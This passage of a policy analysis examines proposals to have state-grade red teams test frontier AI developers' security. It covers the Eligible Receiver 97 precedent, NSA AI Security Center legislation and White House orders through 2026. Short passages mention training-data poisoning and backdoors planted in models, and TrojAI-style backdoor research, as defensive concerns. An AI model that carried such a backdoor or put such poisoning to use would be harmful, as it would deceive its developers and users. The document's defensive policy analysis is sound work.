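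The story that opens *AI Integrity*, set in 2028, has the same problem. Chinese operatives trick engineers into revealing their credentials, stay in the company's network and work out how its filters behave. They then leave poisoned code in public repositories for the company to collect. The break-in gives them only knowledge, and the poison arrives from outside the network. An intelligence team might not report that it could read a filter, because the team had changed nothing. The private firm could not tell whether a real intruder would have seen that filter. IAPS also does not know how to test this kind of attack, because the poison enters during pre-training.

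Separate tests can also exaggerate the danger. To corrupt a model, an intruder may have to copy large datasets or stay hidden for months until the next training run. This might set off an alarm on Alder's real network, but the replica may not have that alarm.

IAPS has no answer to the objection, but two changes would largely address it. First, the intelligence team could give the private firm an exact record of the access it obtained, and at least one round on the replica could start with only that access. Second, the intelligence team could plant harmless, marked records in Alder's real training data, while one executive who knew about the exercise made sure staff removed them before training. Alder would learn whether an intruder could alter the data and whether anyone noticed, without risking a model. IAPS already recommends planting known malicious samples to check that a filter works,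 so the second change would be a small extension.

### Eligible Receiver 97

IAPS cites Eligible Receiver 97 as its historical precedent. In that exercise, an NSA team attacked the US military's networks in June 1997. The idea came from Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, then the NSA's director. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) describes how Minihan spent a year getting permission. A 1990 presidential directive allowed such tests with the defense secretary's written consent, which William Perry gave. Lawyers restricted the team to equipment and software that anyone could buy.

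The team of 25 spent three and a half months studying the networks, and hardly anyone else knew about it. When an NSA security officer noticed the agency's lawyer coming in at odd hours, the lawyer came under investigation for espionage.

The scenario began with a tabletop game in which North Korean and Iranian hackers attacked power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, describe this part as "simulated" and based on an assessment of actual weaknesses. The attack on military networks was real. Declassified documents examined in Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) also revealed a third part, in which role-players staged mock terrorist attacks and hijacked a ship. This part used intelligence from the NSA team's successes, so the exercise that IAPS cites did connect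 its stages.

The organisers had set aside two weeks for the network attack, but the team penetrated the whole defence network in four days. On the first day it entered the centre that would transmit the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, or had one like "12345". When the Joint Staff's intelligence office proved harder to enter, a team member telephoned, claimed to be from technical support and got the password. Kaplan reports that only one person in the department, a Marine technical officer, responded effectively, by taking his server offline. The team also found real intruders and traced them to French internet addresses.

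The exercise persuaded people whom briefings had failed to persuade. John Hamre, who was about to become deputy defense secretary, had told Minihan that his warnings were giving him a headache. After seeing photographs of discarded password lists and hearing recordings of officers giving their passwords to strangers, Hamre asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, but nobody was.

Repairs began quickly but took a long time. According to the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, the NSA soon passed on 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities and planned visits to the affected commands within three weeks. *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) found that the agency that ran the networks still needed months to restore its systems fully. In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, intruders used a well-known software flaw to enter military computers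 again. Officials feared a coordinated attack connected with operations in the Gulf, but the FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California.

IAPS writes that the findings "directly catalyzed" what later became US Cyber Command. Martelle also links the two directly, but the real intrusions played a large part. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) credits both events with prompting the Pentagon to set up a joint task force in December 1998. Cyber Command followed only in 2010, after several reorganisations. Richard Marshall, the NSA lawyer who came under investigation, said in Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* that the department had applied some of the lessons and postponed others for reasons of policy and money.

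### How far the precedent reaches

Eligible Receiver differed from the proposed programme in ways that matter for a private company.

| | Eligible Receiver 97 | IAPS programme |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the target | The Department of Defense | Private AI companies |
| Consent | The defense secretary, in writing | Each volunteer, with possible compulsion in year three |
| Attackers' tools | Publicly available ones only | Not specified |
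| Real attack | Military networks | The developer's infrastructure |
| Simulated attack | Power grids and emergency telephone lines | Corruption of a model, on test equipment |
| Who can order repairs | The department's own leaders | The company, with no outside body to compel it |

IAPS presents the exercise as having exposed weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as in government. But nobody carried out the infrastructure attack, which was the part that concerned private companies. Sobczak notes that the utilities were not included. Hamre said in 1998 that the team was not allowed to take down the power system but had to prove it knew how. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that the Pentagon had published no evidence for this, and that one scenario relied on people panicking over an email and all calling 911 at once.

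The IAPS programme could have the same problem, because it would also simulate the most damaging part of the attack and classify the results. A developer could dispute findings from a replica by pointing out that its real systems are different, and outsiders could not judge who was right. Secrecy also kept others from learning much from Eligible Receiver. More than 20 years later, the head of the NSA team, Michael Sare, was still trying to get the documents declassified so that others could use them as a case study.

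The exercise supports testing by any competent team, at least for an organisation that has never had a serious test. It does not show that developers need an intelligence service to attack them. Minihan (1998), in *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, told the Senate that the exercise had shown how much damage fewer than 30 people could do with little money. The team was larger than in RAND's OC3 class but far smaller than in OC4, and it had no secret tools. A developer that has already fixed its passwords would learn less from a repeat of the exercise.

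The precedent does support the pilot's other aim, creating pressure for reform. A recording of an organisation's own staff giving away a password is harder to dismiss than a consultant's report. An AI company's chief executive could also act faster than the Pentagon, which had to settle rivalries between the military services before its task force could start work. But if the chief executive chose not to act, nobody in the IAPS programme could order the company to do so.

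CISA has more recent experience that fits the programme better. In early 2023 its red team attacked a civilian federal agency without notice. CISA describes this type of assessment as a long simulation of a state's operations, after which the attackers work directly with the organisation they attacked. CISA has also attacked a critical-infrastructure organisation that asked for a test, and it published the team's methods and the lessons in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* without naming the organisation. According to Bennet's *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (2026), CISA released findings from two more critical-infrastructure assessments in August 2026. These cases show that a federal team can attack an outside organisation with its consent, and that the government can publish more of the results than IAPS would allow.

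The NSA already works with a private firm on a simpler kind of test. Since 2024 it has offered small defence contractors free penetration tests using software from Horizon3.ai that attacks their internal networks automatically, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. The closest forerunner IAPS mentions for attacks on the models themselves is TrojAI, an intelligence-community research programme on hidden backdoors. IAPS cites it in a separate recommendation, as a model for research in which one team plants a backdoor and another tries to find it.

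## What Congress has proposed for the NSA's AI Security Center

The IAPS pilot could begin with volunteers, but compulsory tests in its third year would probably require an act of Congress. Congress has already passed two laws about the NSA's AI Security Center, an obvious place to run such a programme, and members have introduced several more bills. Together, these laws and bills would give the Center a growing role in protecting AI developers. But both laws, and the two bills written specifically to stop the theft of advanced AI, have the Center write guidance, and none of the four requires a test attack on a developer.

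### A test bed that dropped out of the law

The NSA set up the AI Security Center in September 2023, before any statute required it, and placed it in the part of the agency that works with private companies on cybersecurity. In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have written the Center into law and required it to run a research test bed, a protected computing environment for outside researchers. The bill expired at the end of that congressional term.

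The idea remained for a time in the Senate's draft of the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets rules for the intelligence agencies. AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) preserves the draft, under which the NSA would have given academic and company researchers subsidised access to developers' own models if the developers consented. The NSA could have used contracts to encourage them to consent. Because the researchers would have studied the models, this was closer to model evaluation than to a test of physical or network security.

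Congress passed the intelligence act in December 2024 as Division F of that year's defence act, without the test bed. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, gives the Center two specific jobs, which are to develop guidance on defending against "counter-artificial intelligence" and to promote the secure use of AI among defence contractors and the managers of the government's most sensitive systems.

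The statute defines counter-AI as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or for learning to manipulate it, in order to subvert that system or an adjacent one. Hostile prompts fit this definition and distillation probably does, but bribing an administrator to copy model weights does not obviously fit. The Center's first statutory mandate therefore mostly covered attacks on models. *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (Federal News Network, 2024) reports that the Center's officials had wider ambitions and wanted to work with leading AI companies to stop foreign states from tampering with models or stealing advances.

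Section 6504 also lets the NSA's director give the Center any other function he considers appropriate. That may allow the Center to test a developer that volunteers, but it doesn't require such tests or give the director any power over a developer that refuses.

The law protects the Center from closure until December 2027, and the director must explain any closure to the congressional intelligence committees at least six months beforehand. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency planned five new mission centres and expected to start in October. The NSA could give the new AI centre some of the AI Security Center's work, but the law still requires a separate AI Security Center for at least another year.

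### The House bill's security playbook

The theft of advanced AI became the main subject of these proposals in June 2025, when Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would have the NSA, through the Center, write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI against theft by states and other well-resourced attackers.

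The NSA would have to identify weaknesses in advanced data centres and at AI developers, the components and know-how that would most help a thief, and strategies for detecting, preventing and responding to attacks. It would send the intelligence committees a first report within 90 days of enactment and a final one within 270. It could keep its detailed methods and intelligence assessments in a classified annex, but it would have to publish one version of the final report and write general guidelines that companies could read.

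The most unusual part concerns the government's own role. The NSA would identify which levels of security, "if any", would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would then analyse how the government would be involved, and describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in "a highly secure governmental environment". At a minimum, the description would have to consider:

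- protection of the weights and control of access to them
- vetting and security clearances for staff
- counterintelligence
- plans for emergencies

This resembles the government project that Aschenbrenner thought necessary, and RAND's view that developers will need help from the national security community to reach SL5. The bill would not start such a project. Under a separate clause, nothing in the paragraph on levels of security authorises or requires regulation or enforcement. The list of things to consider omits testing, though a plan for a site meant to withstand a top-priority state operation would be incomplete without it. The words "at a minimum" allow the NSA to add it.

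### What the Senate bill changed

The Senate counterpart, S. 3202, followed in November 2025. FedScoop and others called its product a playbook too, but the bill never uses that word and calls for "security guidance". The Senate bill also omits the whole passage about government involvement. *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, says the guidance would establish contingency plans. The Senate bill requires strategies for responding to and recovering from attacks, but only the House bill mentions contingency plans, as part of its hypothetical project.

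The Senate bill is broader in other respects. It covers sabotage as well as theft, so it would include the backdoors that worry Miyazono and IAPS. It also covers the AI supply chain, which it defines to include training data, software frameworks and the computers that train or run a model. It requires the guidance to include measures such as procedures for protecting weights and vetting staff, and it requires classified material that the NSA can use to brief companies.

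The House bill would have the NSA review industry documents on AI security, while the Senate bill limits the review to publicly available ones. Neither bill gives the NSA power to demand anything, but under the House wording it might ask developers for their internal security plans. Both bills direct the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to secure models against states. RAND, which runs such centres, fits that description.

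Site visits are the closest thing to a security test in either bill, but their stated purpose limits their usefulness. The NSA must engage with developers "to assess and anticipate the capabilities of highly advanced" AI systems, and a visit is one way to do so. An official who visited Alder under this clause would be there to learn what Alder's models can do. He could look at the building's physical security, but he would have no instruction to test it.

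| | H.R. 3919 (House) | S. 3202 (Senate) | Section 6601 (law since December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AI Security Playbook | Security guidance | Security guidance |
| Threat | Theft | Theft or sabotage | Theft, though the NSA must also study weaknesses to sabotage |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | The same, if foreign | States |
| Plan for government-built systems | Yes | No | No |
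| How the NSA learns about developers | Industry documents, interviews, roundtables, site visits | The same, but public documents only | Voluntary collaboration |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Optional |
| Attack on a developer | None | None | None |

### What became law in December 2025

Neither bill passed under its own name, but Congress enacted a shorter provision similar to both. It is section 6601 of the intelligence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, again as Division F of the defence act. The section brings theft from developers into the Center's statutory mandate by adding a third specific duty, which is to provide guidance for defending AI technologies from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025).

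The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the points in the supply chain or development process where a state could gain most. It must also identify strategies for protection and recovery. It may collaborate with willing companies and researchers and lend them computing resources.

The law omits much of the detail in the two bills. It does not define "advanced" technologies, whereas S. 3202 defines them by the harm their theft would cause. The law also does not mention model weights or staff vetting. The director must publish the guidance and may update it "from time to time", but the law sets no deadline for the first edition. He also decides which agencies, researchers and companies receive it, and whether it is classified. He could therefore satisfy the law with a classified document for a few companies, and outsiders could not judge its quality.

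The Center wrote guidance on AI security before Congress required any on theft. It published its first unclassified advice, on deploying AI systems securely, in 2024. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* also describes joint guidance with the FBI, CISA and foreign governments on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. Section 6601 usefully directs the Center's work towards theft by states, but the work it requires is still guidance.

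Another section of the same defense act may eventually have more force. It instructs the defense secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon uses, with requirements that weigh costs against benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section's title refers to procurement, and a buyer can insist on measures that would otherwise only be recommended in guidance. However, the section assigns this job to the Pentagon, not the Center.

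### Threat warnings and a new test bed in the fiscal 2027 bills

The Senate's pending intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, would give the Center two new tasks. Section 701 would require a three-year pilot, starting within 180 days of enactment, in which the Center shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. This could include signs of state intrusion into a company's network, attempts to copy a model's abilities through its public service, and sabotage of training data.

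The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) describes the recipients as frontier developers, but the bill defines them as anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI models or their critical infrastructure and supplies an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. This definition could include a small contractor and would exclude a frontier developer that sold nothing to either. It also requires each recipient to be a US citizen, which is an odd condition for a company, so the drafters presumably meant American firms.

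The pilot could improve a red-team exercise by giving the Center a way to share intelligence with companies. Gekker and colleagues wanted realistic intelligence to guide the assumptions that private testers make about a state. But a recipient may share the intelligence only with the government's intelligence agencies and eligible companies, unless the director expressly allows otherwise. If Alder learned that a foreign service was targeting its login software, it might need the NSA's permission before sharing this with the security firm it had hired to imitate that service.

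The director may also consider a company's security maturity when choosing participants. This protects the intelligence, but it could exclude the developers that most need a warning.

Section 704 would bring back the test bed. Congress.wiki lists a section of the same name in the Senate's fiscal 2026 bill, and much of the wording comes from the 2024 draft. The new version adds testing of models before release, again only with the developer's consent. The NSA would use the results to advise developers on securing their models and preventing foreign misuse, and any action by developers would be voluntary.

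Section 704 shows signs of copying. It directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also moves the existing duty to write anti-theft guidance to a paragraph number that is already in use, so the cross-references point to the wrong rules. Lawyers can easily fix these errors, but they suggest that nobody had thought hard about how the test bed and the anti-theft work fit together. This matters because a test bed that holds unreleased models gives spies another place to look for them.

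Section 710 deals with whether the NSA would reveal the zero-days it used against a developer, which is a problem in Nevo's plan. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for its own operations. The section would require the NSA's director to evaluate whether this process is good enough at identifying AI vulnerabilities, then report to Congress. It would not require the NSA to disclose anything to Alder.

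The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that H.R. 9624, the House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, would "codify and expand" the Center's role and strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats. The Center has been in statute since 2024, so expanding its role would matter more than codifying it, but the announcement lists no new duties.

### The nearest provisions to an adversarial test

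Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana offered the proposal closest to state-grade testing, an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have the Pentagon run a programme to "construct, prototype, and perform testing and evaluation on highly secure data centers". One aim would be to resist attacks by "nation-state adversaries". The Pentagon's research office would lead the programme, in consultation with the NSA's director and the head of CAISI.

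This goes further than any of the guidance clauses, because officials would have to test an actual building against a state's methods. It resembles Nevo's small prototype centres and the SL5 Task Force's mock sites. But "testing and evaluation" is broad enough that officials could satisfy it with laboratory checks of equipment. They would also be testing a demonstration site, so Alder could copy a design that had passed without anyone testing Alder's own staff, suppliers or networks.

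H.R. 9363, a bill from the House science committee, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department, with a name very similar to that of the existing CAISI. According to Modern Action's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the new centre would study powerful AI systems and help write voluntary standards. Companies could choose whether to join its tests, and it could not regulate them. The centre would test models, and the bill would leave the NSA's separate work on theft in place.

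### Where the measures stand in December 2026

Two of the measures are law. The rest will expire unless they pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| Measure | Task for the AI Security Center | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6504, fiscal 2025 | Guidance on counter-AI; promotion of secure use | Law since December 2024 |
| Section 6601, fiscal 2026 | Guidance against theft by states | Law since 18 December 2025 |
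| H.R. 3919 | Playbook against theft | With the House Intelligence Committee since June 2025 |
| S. 3202 | Guidance against theft and sabotage | With the Senate Intelligence Committee since November 2025 |
| S. 4615, fiscal 2027 | Threat-sharing pilot; test bed for models | On the Senate calendar since May 2026; committee report in August |
| H.R. 9624, fiscal 2027 | An expanded role | Approved in committee by voice vote, 20 July 2026 |

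H.R. 3919 and S. 3202 are much less urgent now that section 6601 contains their central duty. The two fiscal 2027 bills have a better chance if they become part of the defence act, as in the last two years. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the defence bill that the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. In November, *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, still cited the defence act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

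Negotiators often shorten the intelligence provisions at this stage. They removed the test bed in 2024, and the 2025 law has none of the deadlines in H.R. 3919 and S. 3202. Sections 701 and 704 could still be changed or cut before the text is final.

### Sponsors' reasons and the objections

The sponsors mainly cite competition with China and other rivals. Senator Young said that foreign adversaries were racing to steal advanced AI and that the US had to stay ahead of them. His co-sponsor Kelly pointed to how much of the economy, defence and critical infrastructure now depends on AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee and co-sponsored H.R. 3919, called AI a strategic asset rather than another technology trend (Mitchell, 2025, *House China select committee members introduce bill to develop AI security playbook*). In these statements, the sponsors give good reasons to protect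 developers but do not explain why guidance would be enough.

Judging by the limits in the bills, one objection the legislators expected was that security advice from an intelligence agency could turn into regulation. H.R. 3919 therefore has its clause against enforcement, and S. 4615 bars the threat-sharing pilot from setting standards, requirements or even best practices. These limits make it easier for a company to talk to the NSA, but they also leave a developer free to ignore a precise warning.

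Civil liberties are another concern. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA in April 2024 for records about the agency's own use of AI. The suit came before H.R. 3919 and S. 3202 and does not challenge them, but the bills could make it even harder for outsiders to learn what the NSA does. Section 701 would exempt everything that companies share under the pilot from public-records law. There are sound reasons for this, since a list of Alder's weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, but journalists and voters would have to trust the congressional committees to notice any abuse. The same section does, however, include a statement that it authorises no new collection of intelligence on Americans.

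A more practical objection is that developers already have plenty of advice. RAND's measures have been public since 2024, and its reviewers still found OpenAI and Anthropic short of SL4. The NSA could add secret information that RAND lacks, such as the methods a particular foreign intelligence service is using, and that alone may justify the guidance. But the guidance would not fix known flaws that a company leaves open, such as those Harris and Harris report at OpenAI.

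### The clause that would create a testing programme

Congress would not need a new agency or a long bill to order tests. It could add one more function to the Center's list in section 6504, along these lines:

> Testing, at least once a year, whether a team using the methods of a nation-state adversary can steal or alter the model weights of any developer of covered artificial intelligence technologies, and reporting the results to that developer.

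The sentence changes the Center's task from writing a document about AI technology in general to testing a particular company's defences by attempting a theft. The words "or alter" add sabotage, which the main duty in section 6601 leaves out. The words "a team" allow the Center to hire private testers for the parts of the work they can do. Congress would also have to define "covered", and could borrow the definition from S. 3202.

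This clause would bind only the NSA. Alder could still refuse to let the team in, so a second clause would have to apply to developers. Congress could impose a direct duty, with a penalty for refusal, or it could use the government's buying power:

> No element of the intelligence community or the Department of Defense may purchase access to a model from a developer that has refused such a test, or has failed to repair a critical fault by the date the Director sets.

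The purchasing rule is a smaller step than the direct duty, because section 701 already limits its pilot to companies that supply those agencies. The rule would also give someone the power to enforce repairs, which neither Nevo's plan nor the IAPS pilot does. Because it depends on federal contracts, it would not cover developers that sell nothing to those agencies, and only the direct duty would cover them.

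## What the White House has ordered and agreed, 2023 to 2026

The White House can act without a vote in Congress by giving orders to federal agencies or persuading companies to sign a pledge. Between October 2023 and September 2026, it produced seven documents on testing or protecting frontier AI, all of which provide in some way for testing models. Only one, a memorandum from June 2026, has wording that could cover an attack on a developer's defences, and it applies only to companies that agree.

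| Document | Does it provide for testing the model? | Does it provide for testing the developer's defences? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes: large developers report their red-team results | No: they only describe their security | Revoked |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes: voluntary tests by the Commerce Department, classified ones by the NSA | No: agencies study threats to the supply chain | Rescinded |
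| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes: evaluations by CAISI | No: agencies help developers protect their work | Current policy |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Yes: a classified test of hacking ability | No | In force, voluntary for developers |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Yes: for AI that national security agencies use | Possibly: "joint AI red-team exercises" | In force, voluntary for developers |
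| Testing framework, August 2026 | Yes: hacking ability | Unknown, because the rules are private | In use, voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Yes: companies monitor their models and auditors check the controls | Not required | First deadlines on 31 December |

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 mostly assigned work to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it that way. But it also used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the physical and cyber security around the training run and the weights, and hand over their red-team test results. The order defined AI red-teaming as a search for flaws in an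 AI system, such as harmful outputs, so those results concerned the model.

The Commerce Department would therefore have received a developer's own description of its defences, with no evidence that they worked. Alder would not have had to send a description for Birch, because it trained the model with only 6 × 10^25 operations. Still, none of the six later documents places a comparable duty on developers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

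Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided the testing of models between two agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, became the developers' main contact in government and was to test at least two frontier models before release, with the companies' consent. The NSA's AI Security Center was to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. To counter foreign interference, intelligence agencies were to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for a state to compromise them. Their list would be a good plan of attack for a red team, but the memorandum did not provide for such a team.

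CAISI works with developers under voluntary agreements. The early ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests or cover every frontier developer. In *After Mythos*, IAPS adds that the existing agreements seem designed only for models a company intends to release, so they may miss its most capable ones. IAPS wants CAISI to negotiate access to internal models, and Congress to give the centre a basis in law and at least $84 million a year. Both changes would help CAISI learn much more about Alder's models, but not about how well Alder guards them.

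Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept CAISI in this role. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. The plan separately recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also calls for technical standards for high-security data centres. Testers could check a data centre against such a standard, but the plan does not mention a test. Ten months later, IAPS was still urging the White House to speed up work on these standards.

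### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump nearly signed a different version of this order. According to Fortune (2026), he cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed the final version on 2 June without a ceremony. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the full text, and section 3 sets out the process for new models:

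1. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
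5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

Developers can decline at every stage. The order also rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Suppose Alder takes part. It finished training Birch on 1 March, wants to give several banks and power companies early access on 1 May, and plans to release it on 1 June. Government testers could have Birch from 1 April. They would soon discover that it can break into hardened browsers, and the director could designate it. The weights would have been on Alder's servers for a month before the testers started, and no step in the process would involve checking those servers.

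The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so the period would never begin if Alder kept Birch for its own staff. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at AI research. A rival state might want such a model even more than one that excels at hacking.

The order's opening section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But the tasks the order gives agencies are defending government networks, finding and fixing software flaws, and prosecuting criminals who hack with AI. A clearinghouse for software flaws would help Alder indirectly, because spies can't use a flaw once it is repaired. The order's only security conditions for frontier models apply to the government's access, which must come with protections against leaks and insiders. These are sensible,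 since the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers. But they don't change the security of the developer's own copy of the weights.

The designation could still be useful for state-grade testing. It identifies models that a foreign service would want for hacking, and the White House could have the NSA offer a developer a test attack once its model is designated. But under the present rules, a developer that did not want the attack could avoid designation by never requesting it. The Congressional Research Service lists non-participation as a possible gap, along with narrow criteria and reviews too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

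### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors. If the benchmark tested attacks on browsers but not on power station control systems, a model that was dangerous only to power stations would pass, and outside researchers could not point out the gap because the benchmark is classified.

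The order's wording is less definite than this criticism implies. Several agencies develop the benchmark together, and the sentence about the director follows the clause about the threshold. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold and "the Federal Government" judges each model. But the order names no one else to judge the models, so the Federation's reading is probably right in practice.

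The Federation's remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. It suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The Federation accepts that another stage would take time and money, but argues that the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

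This would protect the process from developers better than from the NSA. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. A centre might hesitate to tell part of its main customer that a benchmark was wrong, though a second group of experts with clearances would still be better than none.

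A state-grade test run entirely by the NSA would have the same problem. If the agency chose which developer to attack, carried out the attack and judged the result, nobody could tell whether a developer had passed because its defences were strong or because the attack was weak. One of these research centres could review the plan before the attack and the record afterwards, even if it lacked the skill to carry out the attack.

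### The June memorandum's red-team clause

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the document that comes closest to providing for state-grade testing. It rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum and is mainly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, but Section 4(c) is about protecting developers. That section gives the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI.

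The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint research, better physical and cyber security at data centres, and "joint AI red-team exercises". The memorandum does not define that last phrase. In Order 14110 it meant testing a model, and it could mean that here too, since the partnerships are also meant to counter distillation. But most of the list concerns protecting companies from outsiders, which suggests that the exercises would involve attacking the companies' defences. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring leaves out "AI" and refers to joint red-team exercises. The wording is broad enough for both meanings, so if Alder agreed to let the NSA try to steal Birch, the agency could cite this clause.

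A "joint" exercise may be an easier test than a real attack. If Alder's security staff work alongside the NSA team, the exercise will not show whether they would have noticed the team on their own. But the clause does not require this, and a single Alder executive could take part for the company without the security staff knowing.

The partnerships may also include technical support of the kind defence contractors receive. The NSA already gives small contractors free automated penetration tests, so it could offer the same to a frontier developer without any new authority. Such a test would find old software and weak passwords and would be a reasonable place to begin, but it would not resemble an OC4 attack.

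Section 2(c) of the memorandum could also support a compulsory test. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US personnel depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency cannot be sure of this from a developer's written policies, so it could require Alder, as a condition of its contract, to let a team try to alter the model that the agency uses. This would test for tampering, which RAND's requirements omit. It would cover unreleased models only if the contract extended to the systems where Alder builds them.

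In May, IAPS had made a narrower recommendation that the AI Security Center extend its existing partnerships to frontier developers to detect and analyse threats. The memorandum also mentions red-team exercises, but they are optional for both the agencies and the companies. The partnerships were due by 3 October 2026, and section 4(c) does not require anyone to report on them. The memorandum also has a classified annex, due in September. The public text therefore does not show whether the NSA has attacked a developer under this clause, or plans to.

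### The August framework and the NSA in practice

The White House finished the voluntary framework required by Order 14409 on time, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 4 August. The framework's tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks before it is released more widely. The same day, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to try to end confusion about the rules.

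Secrecy limited how much the meeting could achieve. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy that the government had decided not to publish the framework. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes the benchmark harder to game, but that does not justify hiding the procedure. Before volunteering, a developer needs to know how the government would protect its model, and it cannot judge that without seeing the rules.

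In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in the testing programme, but he did not say which companies were taking part. With full access, the NSA would learn which developers are most worth protecting, but not how well protected they are.

The process may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He did not name the models or the legal power the administration had used. In July the Congressional Research Service had mentioned one such case, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.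 Order 14409 is unlikely to be the authority for these decisions, since it explicitly does not authorise compulsory approval. The government may have relied on another law, or on companies' reluctance to refuse.

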